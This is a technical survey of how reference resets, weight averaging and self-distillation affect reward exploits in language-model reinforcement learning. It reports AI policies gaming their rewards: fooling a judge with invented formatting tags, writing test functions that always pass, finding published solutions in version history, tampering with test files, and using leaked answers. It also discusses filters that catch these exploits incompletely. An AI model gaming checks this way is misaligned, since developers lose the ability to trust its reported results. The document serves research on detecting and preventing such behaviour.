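### What moving the reference does to an exploit

The KL-penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

and the policy that maximizes it gives each output y a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

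A policy at this optimum stops changing because the pulls of the reward and the reference cancel out. Once engineers replace the reference with the current policy, the reward can move the policy further in the same direction until it reaches the next optimum.

This applies equally to useful skills and exploits. Suppose the starting model uses an exploit 1% of the time, the exploit earns 1 more reward than honest work, and β is 0.5. Each round of training to the optimum then multiplies the reference policy's odds of using the exploit by e², or about 7.4.

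| Rounds of training | Exploit rate with the original reference | Exploit rate with a new reference each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 7% | 36% |
| 3 | 7% | 80% |
| 4 | 7% | 97% |

With the original reference policy, the exploit stays at 7% throughout training, but three reference resets allow it to become dominant. If the behavior were instead a rare but correct method of proof, the same resets would seem to produce a breakthrough after a plateau.

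If engineers repaired the reward after round 4, so that honest work earned 1 more than the exploit, the optimal rate of the exploit would be about 0.1% with the original reference. With the 97% policy as the new reference, it would still be 80%, because the penalty now discourages the policy from giving up the exploit. Further resets would bring the rate down to 36%, then 7%, then 1%, so moving the reference does not make the exploit permanent, but restoring the old reference or removing the penalty would reduce it faster. These figures assume that training reaches each optimum, which it may not if the policy almost never samples honest work. Elastic Reset works in the opposite direction from ProRL, by moving the weights themselves back toward the starting model.

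### A theory of reference resets

The table shows only where each round ends. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy gets there in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and found a different argument for resets. They constructed a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and proved that plain policy-gradient training can make that answer exponentially rare while average reward keeps rising. They call this *coverage collapse*. It happens even with exact gradients, so better sampling would not prevent it, and escaping it takes exponentially many steps.

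The cause is the weak training signal for rare answers described earlier. A common, good answer can gain probability faster than a rare, perfect one, which loses probability as a result. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't help, because it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward. By the time a weak penalty has much effect, the best answer's probability is already close to zero.

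Regular resets permit a much stronger penalty, because each round needs to make only a small improvement. If every round reaches its optimum, the best answer's probability never falls. The remaining shortfall in reward after t rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta\,\log C}{t}$$

where C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a best answer. With C at 6 and β at 1, 18 rounds bring the policy within 0.1 of the maximum reward. For a simplified kind of policy, Huang and colleagues proved that versions of PPO and of the algorithm behind the Kimi language models achieve this with a manageable number of samples and updates even when each round is only approximately solved.

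ProRL and DeepSeek's training are cited as practical methods related to the theory, but ProRL fits it only loosely. Its penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, was far weaker than the proofs require, so the theorem doesn't explain why run 2 recovered. The guarantee also concerns the answers that the reward function scores highest, so if the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, resets help the policy reach it efficiently.

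### Preference training with a moving reference

Methods that learn from a fixed set of preferences also use a reference. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each training example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. The algorithm increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and the weight of each example in the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{s}}$$

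where s is β times the amount by which the policy has widened the log-probability gap between the two answers since the reference. At the start s is 0 and the weight is 0.5. When s reaches 4, the weight is 0.018 and the example has almost no further effect. Replacing the reference with the policy returns the weight to 0.5, and training resumes on preferences the model had already learned.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried this with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. They either replaced the reference every 512 steps or mixed 60% of the policy's weights into it at every step. After five mixtures only 1% of the original reference remains, so it follows the policy almost immediately. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries. With periodic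 replacement, the DPO version won 49.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 41.0%. The advantage was larger for IPO and KTO. With continuous mixing, the DPO version lost more often than it won.

Ordinary preference training tends to make answers worse once the model has moved far enough from the reference. In dialogue tests with a smaller model, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that models trained with a moving reference gave better answers than ordinarily trained models at the same distance from the starting model. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference did not have the same effect. This is evidence against the worry that moving the reference must make over-optimization worse. But preference training on fixed examples never samples new answers, so it gives a policy less opportunity than reinforcement learning does to find and reinforce an exploit.

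### Do reference resets prevent reward hacking?

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets in a setting where the policy could exploit its reward. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts using a learned reward model, then judged the summaries with a stronger reward model as a proxy for true quality. The figures are win rates against reference summaries.

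| Starting model | DPO | DPO, moving reference | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO a lot in three of the four models, but a moving reference made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets worked better than a weaker fixed penalty, even though the two should work equally well if each round reached its optimum. In that case, i rounds with a penalty of β would end at the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/i. Reducing the penalty on that schedule didn't match the resets either.

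Their explanation is that the result depends on the path the policy takes during training. Their runs with resets used a penalty several times stronger and continued each round well after the reward had leveled off. In that time, the gradients shrank, the policy settled where small changes to its weights barely affected the reward, and the training reward model came to agree more closely with the stronger reward model. The policy therefore began the next round from a point where its reward was more reliable. Longer rounds worked better but needed many more updates, so part of the gain required extra computation.

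The advantage of resets did not carry over reliably to general instruction following. On the AlpacaFarm benchmark, Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% with resets, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% with a fixed reference. A direct penalty on large gradients scored higher than both at every size.

The study's clearest reward exploit appeared on grade-school mathematics problems judged by a small language model. Without any penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a fixed reference, accuracy instead rose to 55.5%, so staying close to a model that had never learned the trick helped. The team did not try reference resets in that experiment, and none of their tests began with a policy that already relied on an exploit.

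## Elastic Reset and Reset Replay in language-model fine-tuning

ProRL's resets left the policy's own weights unchanged, but those in Elastic Reset and Reset Replay change them. Neither method replaces weights with random values, as the resets of Atari and robot agents did. Those agents could relearn from a replay buffer, but a language model learned its grammar, facts and programming skills from pretraining text that the reinforcement-learning run doesn't include. A policy with random weights would also write random tokens, which would almost never earn a reward to learn from.

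Resets in language-model fine-tuning therefore return the model to its own earlier weights, or move it part of the way back. A partial reset can work because taking a weighted average of two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually produces a model that also performs well (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024, *WARP*).

### Elastic Reset step by step

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, wanted to limit *drift*, the loss of pretrained abilities or natural language as a model pursues an imperfect reward. Their method adds three operations to ordinary training:

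1. It keeps a running average θ̄ of the policy's weights θ, which starts at the initial model θ₀. After every training step it updates the average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \eta\,\bar\theta + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

2. Every n steps, it sets the policy to the running average.
3. It then sets the running average back to the initial model, and training continues.

Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and training adds 1 to it at every step. With η at 0.9 and a reset every 10 steps, the values are:

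| Moment | Policy | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After 10 steps | 10 | 4.1 |
| After the first reset | 4.1 | 0 |
| After 20 steps | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| After the second reset | 6.8 | 0 |

Without the third operation, the second reset would leave the weight at 8.3 instead of 6.8.

When the method runs with PPO, the critic keeps its learned weights through each reset. Noukhovitch and colleagues treat the critic as a substitute for the replay buffer, since a better critic can guide the policy back to high reward more directly. In a separate test, PPO reached the same reward with less drift when its critic learned during training than when the critic was a frozen reward model. GRPO has no critic, so the method would lose this part of its benefit there.

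### Three tests of reward and drift

The first test used two small translation models, one from French to English and one from English to German. The team fine-tuned them to translate French into German by way of English, using only French and German sentences. The reward did not require the intermediate English to be good. The scores below are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models.

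| Training | German (the task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| French-to-English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With continued practice on the original translation data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With full resets to the initial model | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept nearly all of the improvement in German without making the English any worse. This is the study's best evidence about a reward exploit, because the models were earning reward with bad English and the team could measure the English against human translations. The timing of the resets helped somewhat, though, because they came every 23,000 steps in a run of 50,000, so the final scores come from only 4,000 steps after a reset.

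In the second test, GPT-2 completed IMDB film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Drift was the rise in the model's perplexity on real reviews, a measure of how poorly it predicted them. Elastic Reset finished with a sentiment score of 0.611 and a perplexity of 33.32, compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for PPO. Both differences are smaller than the standard errors. Over the course of training, however, Elastic Reset drifted less than PPO at every level of reward.

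For the third test, the team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes. They used LoRA and reset only the weights it added.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity | Programming problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

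The programming score is useful because it shows, without depending on the reward model, that PPO damaged a related skill and Elastic Reset preserved it. The reward figures are less informative because they average three reward models that were trained on the same upvotes and could share the same flaws. The ± values show the spread between reward models, not between training runs. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no stronger "gold" reward model to stand in for real human preferences, so their scores could hide overfitting to the reward.

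### Comparison with a KL penalty

On the IMDB task, PPO's results depended heavily on the strength of its KL penalty. A stronger penalty gave a better trade-off between reward and drift but slowed training. Elastic Reset with no penalty matched PPO with its best penalty. It did slightly better with a very small penalty (0.001, compared with PPO's 0.1).

A KL penalty strong enough to stop an exploit can also stop useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding task in which models could earn reward for wrong solutions by defining their own test function that always passed. Without a penalty, the exploit rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. A stronger penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers now leave the penalty out. Resets might offer a better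 compromise, but Noukhovitch and colleagues did not test them on an exploit this clear.

### How far back does Elastic Reset go?

The published settings leave this uncertain. With η at 0.99, as in the translation test, the initial model's share of the running average falls below 1% after about 460 steps. By a reset at step 23,000, the average should reflect only the last few hundred steps, and setting it back to the initial model should not affect the next reset.

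The translation results fit this calculation. A version that never reset the average to the initial model scored 32.9 in German and 36.3 in English, the same as the full method. On IMDB, the full method did better than that version. The difference could be noise, or the code might have updated the average less often than the formula implies.

Some of the benefit comes from averaging alone. A running average of the policy's weights during an ordinary PPO run, with no resets, had a better trade-off between reward and drift than the policy, though it improved more slowly than with Elastic Reset. *Rewarded soups* (2023) also suggests that interpolating weights stabilizes performance by reducing variance. If Elastic Reset mostly smooths out recent noise, it can't remove an exploit that the policy adopted thousands of steps earlier, whereas a full reset to the initial model would.

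### Averaging toward the initial model

Later methods controlled the distance more directly. Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind list the use of a running average as a new starting point among the work most similar to WARP. Each round of WARP has three stages:

1. It trains two policies separately, each with a running average of its own weights as the reference policy.
2. It merges them by spherical interpolation, which combines their changes without shrinking them as a plain average would.
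3. It starts the next round only 30% of the way from this round's starting weights to the merged weights.

The third stage is a partial reset that undoes 70% of the round's change. Ramé and colleagues found that this reduced the KL divergence by a larger proportion than the reward. They trained a Gemma model with about 7 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of Mixtral, a larger open model, on a scale where 0 is a tie and 1 means "better". A single run with a moving reference scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, then stopped improving. Each round needs at least two training runs, so part of the gain required extra computation. The team also warns that its reward model was accurate only for policies close to the initial model.

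Suppose a model uses an exploit 1% of the time before training and 99% of the time after. If the log-odds change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true, moving the weights halfway back to their initial values lowers the rate to 50%, and keeping only 30% of the weight change lowers it to 14%. If training instead continues until only one answer in a million is honest, moving halfway back still leaves the exploit rate at 99%, but about 15% of groups of 16 answers would then contain an honest one, up from one group in 62,500. With a repaired reward, the policy could learn quickly from those honest answers.

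Other researchers have used averaged weights only as the reference policy. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, averaged several models to make the reference, and report higher rewards and better performance than PPO. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, used a running average of the policy, as WARP does, when training models for mathematics and web search. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad problems rose from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These gains come from combining the running average with a new way of estimating the KL divergence.

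Their equations show why a reference of this kind can't be relied on to stop an exploit. If the reward pushes steadily in one direction, the penalty slows the policy to a fraction

$$\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta+\alpha\beta\lambda}$$

of its normal speed, where α is the learning rate, β is the strength of the penalty, and λ measures how strongly that direction affects the policy's outputs. The fraction is never zero, so the policy keeps moving and the reference follows it.

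### Full and partial resets under a better reward

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, had the independent judge that Noukhovitch and colleagues lacked. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy against small reward models and scored it with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which played the part of human raters. Training had four rounds. In each, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They started each round's policy in one of three ways:

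| Start of each round | Result by the gold reward |
|---|---|
| The initial model (full reset) | Most robust; improved in every round |
| Partway between the last round's start and end | Improved on average, but the worst runs did not recover |
| The last round's policy (no reset) | Over-optimized again in round two; average never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

Without a reset, the policy's entropy also fell, so it responded less even as the reward model improved. The partial reset worked better with a larger reward model, which had fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

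With full resets, the policy began every round from identical weights, so the improvement between rounds must have come from the reward model. In round one, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far from the initial model, but by round four it stayed positive at the same distance. This is good evidence, in a small model, for combining a reset with a better reward. The reset removed the learned behavior, and the new reward model made the policy less likely to learn it again.

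### Reset Replay

In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sought instead to learn more from a limited set of preference data. Their method, LoRR, combines many updates with regular resets, an idea adapted from reinforcement learning on Atari games.

The Reset Replay paper first looked for primacy bias by repeating the extreme experiment that Nikishin and colleagues had run on a simulated robot. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained for 200 updates on one small batch of mathematics preferences, then trained normally with DPO on the rest of the data. It never caught up in mathematics with a model trained normally throughout. But this doesn't show that the network had lost plasticity. If the test used the 8,000 problems and batches of 128 from the paper's main experiments, a full pass took only about 63 updates, which may have been too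 few to repair the damage.

Liu and colleagues also measured the share of dormant units, which they defined as units whose output varied little between tokens. In the Llama model, this share rose from 7% to 59% under DPO but only to 17% under LoRR. In a Qwen model, it peaked at 44% under DPO and then fell to 26% without any reset. They did not test how fast either model could learn a new task.

LoRR uses each batch of prompts three times. Each *replay* has five steps:

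1. The policy writes five new answers to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
2. LoRR mixes these pairs with pairs from the original data, using more of the policy's own answers in later replays.
3. It resets part of the policy halfway to its initial weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.5\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

4. It trains the policy with a mixture of DPO and supervised training on the preferred answers.
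5. It replaces the reference policy with the current policy.

By default, the reset affects only the output projections of the attention layers, the matrices that pass on what each layer has gathered from other tokens. The team calls this shrink and perturb, but unlike the Atari version it adds no random noise, so it is closer to the weight averaging in Rejuvenation, repeated throughout training.

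### What the Reset Replay results support

The table gives average scores before and after training with DPO. The "repeated" version generates new preference pairs in each of three rounds but does not reset the weights.

| Model and tests | Before | DPO | Repeated DPO | DPO with LoRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, six mathematics benchmarks | 25.6 | 26.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Phi-3 mini, same benchmarks | 23.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
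| Qwen2.5 3B, same benchmarks | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, nine question-answering benchmarks | 16.0 | 19.7 | – | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, same nine benchmarks | 17.3 | 17.0 | – | 17.3 |

The gains outside mathematics are very small, but Liu and colleagues report a clear improvement on MMLU-Pro, a broad reasoning test, after training on general preference data.

Even the mathematics gains may be within the noise. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues give LoRR's average for the same Qwen model as 39.9 instead of 38.0. Almost all of the difference comes from two extra correct answers on each of two competition tests, which have only 40 and 30 problems. DPO with a much stronger KL penalty scored 39.6, so LoRR is either slightly ahead of it or clearly behind, depending on which average is used.

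One ablation isolates the effect of resetting the weights. Its scores are for Llama on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on the harder MATH benchmark.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.6 | 36.7 |
| LoRR without the weight reset | 41.7 | 36.1 |
| LoRR, attention projections halfway to initial | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| LoRR, attention projections fully back to initial | 38.3 | 35.3 |
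| LoRR, all layers halfway to initial | 37.8 | 36.5 |

The reset added 1.3 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH, more than the rest of the method contributed. The choice of which layers to reset mattered a lot. Moving every layer halfway back lets little accumulate from one batch to the next, because each reset halves earlier changes and only an eighth of a change remains after three. Resetting the final output layer, which had helped Ren and colleagues' models learn new tasks, gave about the same scores here as plain DPO. None of these figures has error bars, so the ranking of reset locations is tentative.

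Liu and colleagues found that using each batch two, three or five times worked better than using it once, but using it ten times hurt performance even with resets. Using each batch ten times also became less effective late in training. They think the policy overfits the current batch and then writes less varied answers for the next one. Using each batch five times did slightly better than using it three times but took 66% more training time.

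The benefit also varied between models. In tests on five sizes of Qwen3, LoRR raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average score on GSM8K and MATH from 48.0 to 60.5. However, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 43.5 to 41.1 and slightly lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average.

LoRR is weaker evidence about exploits than Elastic Reset. Its tests measured correct answers and did not check whether the policy earned reward without them. Liu and colleagues also did not test it with PPO or with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where many language-model exploits arise. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers that used an exploit, LoRR would select those answers as the best of each five and train the policy on them in every replay. Each reset would weaken the exploit, but the next round of training would reinforce it.

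## Retraining a clean checkpoint in BFS-Prover-V2 and MAI-Thinking-1

Unlike Elastic Reset and Reset Replay, which keep part of the trained weights, self-distillation discards them all and trains a clean checkpoint to imitate the policy's outputs before reinforcement learning restarts. ByteDance used this method to get a theorem prover past its plateaus, and Microsoft used it to recover a trillion-parameter model after training runs collapsed. Neither company reports using it to remove a reward exploit, and whether it could depends on what the imitated outputs contain.

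### A prover stuck in its own style

BFS-Prover-V2 writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a mathematical argument. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to work one step at a time. The compiler displays the remaining goals, and the model proposes a command called a *tactic*, such as splitting the problem into cases. The compiler then rejects the tactic or returns the updated goals. Every tactic on the path to a finished proof earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.

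The training method is *expert iteration*. In each round, the current model runs roughly 10 million searches for proofs of about 3 million formal statements. The team then fine-tunes the model on tactics from the successful proofs and starts the next round with the updated model.

BFS-Prover-V2 leaves the most and least probable tactics out of its training data. Training on tactics the model already considers very likely teaches it little and makes it explore less, which agrees with the mechanism that Petrenko and colleagues derived. The very unlikely tactics were mostly needlessly complicated commands.

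Scores on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, still leveled off after a number of rounds. Xin and colleagues think that the prover had settled into a few styles of proof and no longer found the different approaches that harder problems needed. Their main evidence for this diagnosis is that the remedy worked. The remedy has three steps:

1. The current prover solves all the problems from past rounds again. It is stronger than the versions that found the original proofs, so the new proofs are often shorter and more direct.
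2. The team filters the new tactics by probability, much more strictly than in an ordinary round, and replaces all the old training data with what remains.
3. They train a fresh copy of a general pretrained model on this small dataset.

Retraining makes three passes over the data with a learning rate that starts at 2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with one pass starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ in an ordinary round. The team retrains when scores stagnate or when a round produces a very large amount of new data. In the second case, they skip the strict filtering.

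After a retraining, the new model at first scores lower than the one it replaced. Once it returns to expert iteration, it recovers quickly and passes the old peak. The published curve shows performance rising past each plateau, but the final scores are harder to interpret because they are cumulative, counting problems solved over many searches.

| System | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
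| BFS-Prover-V1, 7 billion parameters | 73.0% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 82.4% |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 86.1% |
| The same 32-billion-parameter model with a planner | 95.1% |

The planner is a separate general-purpose model that breaks a theorem into intermediate results while the system searches for a proof. It accounts for 9 of the points and is unrelated to resets. The fairest comparison is between the two 7-billion-parameter provers, which shows a gain of 9.4 points. That gain also reflects the new problems, the tactic filter and many more rounds of training.

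Xin and colleagues don't compare retraining with an equally long run that kept its weights. Retraining also changed the data and the learning rate, so it is unclear how much the fresh weights contributed. A useful control would train the stuck prover on the cleaned-up proofs. If it improved as much, the better data would explain the gain.

Starting again from a base model is common in theorem proving. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) retrains its base model in every round on all the correct proofs accumulated so far. BFS-Prover-V2 replaces its old proofs instead of adding to them, so the new model doesn't learn the habits of earlier, weaker versions.

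This was a plateau. Lean leaves less room for exploits than most reward functions because its compiler rejects faulty proofs. One possible loophole is that the team used language models to translate many of the problems into Lean, and a mistranslated statement could be trivial to prove.

### Numerical collapse in MAI-Thinking-1

The technical report on Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a reasoning model from June 2026, describes a similar procedure at a far larger scale. The model has about a trillion parameters, with 35 billion active per token. Microsoft trained it with a variant of GRPO over thousands of steps, starting from a base model that had not been trained on written-out reasoning. Early in development, some runs collapsed, and scores on competition mathematics and programming suddenly dropped.

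The cause was numerical. One software system writes the answers and another computes the updates, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO weights each token by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

where the denominator is the token's probability when the policy wrote it. If different systems supply the numerator and the denominator, r can differ from 1 even when the weights haven't changed.

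If the writing system gives a rare token a probability of 0.0001 and the training system gives it 0.01, the ratio is 100. Ordinary clipping does not limit ratios above 1 when the answer has a negative advantage, so in such an answer the token counts for 100 times as much as it should. Microsoft AI saw spikes in the gradient from unclipped ratios and added a second limit, which excludes tokens from the update when their ratio exceeds 50.

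These collapses were not reward exploits, which normally keep the reward high. They don't look like ordinary entropy collapse either, because the recipe controls entropy separately. It loosens the upper clipping limit when entropy falls below 0.3 and tightens it when entropy rises above that.

Microsoft AI warns that going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse was often not viable, because some of the instability was already in the weights many steps earlier. It doesn't report how many steps or the results of any attempted rollbacks, so the warning rests on the team's experience and not on a published test. It is still a good reason not to choose a rollback point just by looking for the last good score.

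The team instead used self-distillation. This replaced every weight that the numerical errors could have damaged, and preserved what the policy had learned by training on its recorded answers.

It didn't remove the cause of the errors. To address that cause, Microsoft changed its software so that both systems use the same 16-bit number format, choose the same parts of the network for each token, and exclude the same unlikely tokens. As Microsoft made these and other improvements, it needed self-distillation less often to recover from collapses.

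Microsoft also used self-distillation when nothing had gone wrong, to transfer the progress of earlier runs to better base models as they became available. The team later combined three specialist models by training one model on traces from all of them. The specialists covered science and mathematics, coding with tools, and helpfulness and safety.

### Choosing the traces

Microsoft AI found that about a million *traces*, which are complete answers with their reasoning, were enough for the new model to match the old policy. Using many more added little and risked narrowing the new model's outputs so much that it could explore little afterward.

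Traces from several strong, late checkpoints worked best. Traces from only the final checkpoint gave weaker results once reinforcement learning resumed. The team suggests that traces from several checkpoints are more varied and therefore lead to better exploration. This is plausible, since a policy often uses fewer approaches as it trains, and slightly earlier versions may still use some that the final one has dropped. Traces from very early in the run made the new model noticeably worse, and it then needed many steps of reinforcement learning to recover.

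For the same number of tokens, using more prompts worked better than using more traces per prompt. Choosing traces at random worked better than choosing the shortest ones or using several other rules. Traces with wrong final answers were about as useful as correct ones, but the team had so many correct traces that it used only those.

The main settings for self-distillation are quite different from those for reinforcement learning:

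| Setting | Self-distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Falls from 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶, or slightly lower for long answers |
| Weight decay | 0.001 | None |
| Pressure to use all parts of the network evenly | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |

The last row concerns the model's *experts*, small subnetworks. Each token uses only a few of them. Training on a narrow set of tasks can leave some experts overused and others idle. Pushing strongly for balance slowed progress during reinforcement learning, so the team did most of the balancing during self-distillation, and the balance carried over.

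They also used a dropout rate of 0.15 during self-distillation, which raised entropy and improved the later reinforcement learning. Dropout had badly lowered scores in Nikishin and colleagues' robot experiments, but there it was active throughout reinforcement learning.

When the traces came from runs with short answers, the new model could lose the ability to handle long texts, so the team mixed in some data from before reinforcement learning. These comparisons are useful advice from a team that ran many of them, but Microsoft AI reports them without scores, so readers cannot judge the size of each effect.

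### What takes the place of the replay buffer

Atari and robot agents could recover from a full reset because a replay buffer preserved their experience. MAI-Thinking-1 preserves experience as saved traces, which its training system keeps in a permanent store. Reusing these traces also saves a lot of computation, since 4,096 of the 4,864 chips in Microsoft's largest reinforcement-learning run were used only to generate answers. BFS-Prover-V2 keeps the problems and uses its best prover to write new solutions, which takes more computation but removes old mistakes. Both methods rely on the clean checkpoint for knowledge from pretraining, which no store of task answers could replace.

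The copied data contains only successful answers, so a model that imitates it has no examples of failure to learn from. A replay buffer contains both successes and failures, along with their rewards, so a new critic can learn which actions to avoid.

Keeping only successful answers can also increase the share that use an exploit. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 20 pass by using an exploit, 30 pass honestly and 50 fail. Exploits make up 20% of all the answers but 40% of the successful ones, so a new model trained only on the successful ones could exploit the reward more often than the old policy did.

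Preferring late traces adds to the problem. If the exploit appeared partway through the run, the late traces show the most skill but also contain the most exploits. In the extreme case described earlier, where only one answer in a million is honest, almost none of the late traces are honest. The engineers would have to use honest answers from before the exploit became common and accept some loss of skill, or get honest answers from another model or from people.

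If enough honest traces remain, though, this method has an advantage over waiting for the policy to recover on its own, because supervised training on honest answers can make them common again immediately. Once engineers have repaired the reward, reinforcement learning has plenty of honest answers to reinforce.

### How well do filters remove exploits?

Microsoft AI notes that, during self-distillation, filters can reject traces that contain reward hacking. It does not report how many traces such a filter removed or how often the new model exploited its reward afterward, so the results do not show that the filter works.

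Microsoft dealt with the exploits it found in coding tasks by changing the tasks. A language model reviewed the policy's work, and people checked the examples it flagged. Some policies had searched the internet for the published solution, found it in the project's version history, or tampered with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted the later history, hid the new tests until grading, and restored any altered test files. Some tampering, such as changing how the testing software behaves, remained hard to block, so the company continued monitoring.

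For the step that combined its specialist models, the team describes only light filtering of the science and coding traces, to remove degenerate reasoning. An undetected exploit in those traces could therefore have reached the combined model.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of filtering in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and coding problems whose prompts leaked the answer. In mathematics, for example, the answer was disguised as a problem number. They stopped training before the model relied completely on the exploit, sampled answers to the training problems and kept the correct ones. They then filtered out suspected exploits and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

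Their filter, GRIFT, computes how the model's weights would change if it trained on each answer. It sorts these changes into two clusters, and a reviewer looks at 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the exploits. In the experiments, a strong language model served as the reviewer. For comparison, the team tested TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the right answer.

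| Model | True accuracy, math | Accuracy with leaked answers, math | True accuracy, code | Accuracy with leaked answers, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without leaks | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |
| Trained with leaks to the end | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuned on random correct answers | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
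| Fine-tuned after TRACE filtering | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| Fine-tuned after GRIFT filtering | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |

True accuracy counts answers that don't depend on the leak, which the team tested by replacing the leak with a wrong answer. Filtering with GRIFT closed a little over a third of the gap to the leak-free model in mathematics and about a fifth in code. On code, fine-tuning on unfiltered correct answers lowered true accuracy, which is expected if selecting for success favors exploits. Filtering with TRACE did no better, so a poor filter may not help.

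Even with GRIFT, only 88% of the selected mathematics answers passed the test with a wrong leak. The experiment also began from a partly exploiting checkpoint, whose weights still made the exploit more likely. Starting from a clean checkpoint might work better. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), filtering the supervised data kept hacking near zero during later reinforcement learning.

Even a few exploits left after filtering can matter if the loophole is still open. MAI-Thinking-1's training sampled a group of 128 answers for each problem. If a new model used an exploit 1% of the time, about 72% of groups (1 − 0.99¹²⁸) would contain at least one exploit for GRPO to reinforce. Filtering alone therefore can't protect a run that returns to the same faulty reward.

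### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Even a filter that removed every visible exploit might not be enough. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect they called *subliminal learning*, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests further. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats unusually often.

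If an exploiting policy could pass on its tendency in the same way, filtering its traces would not help. But Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen students with LoRA, which adds weights whose *rank* limits how complex a change they can make. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% without training. The effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead.

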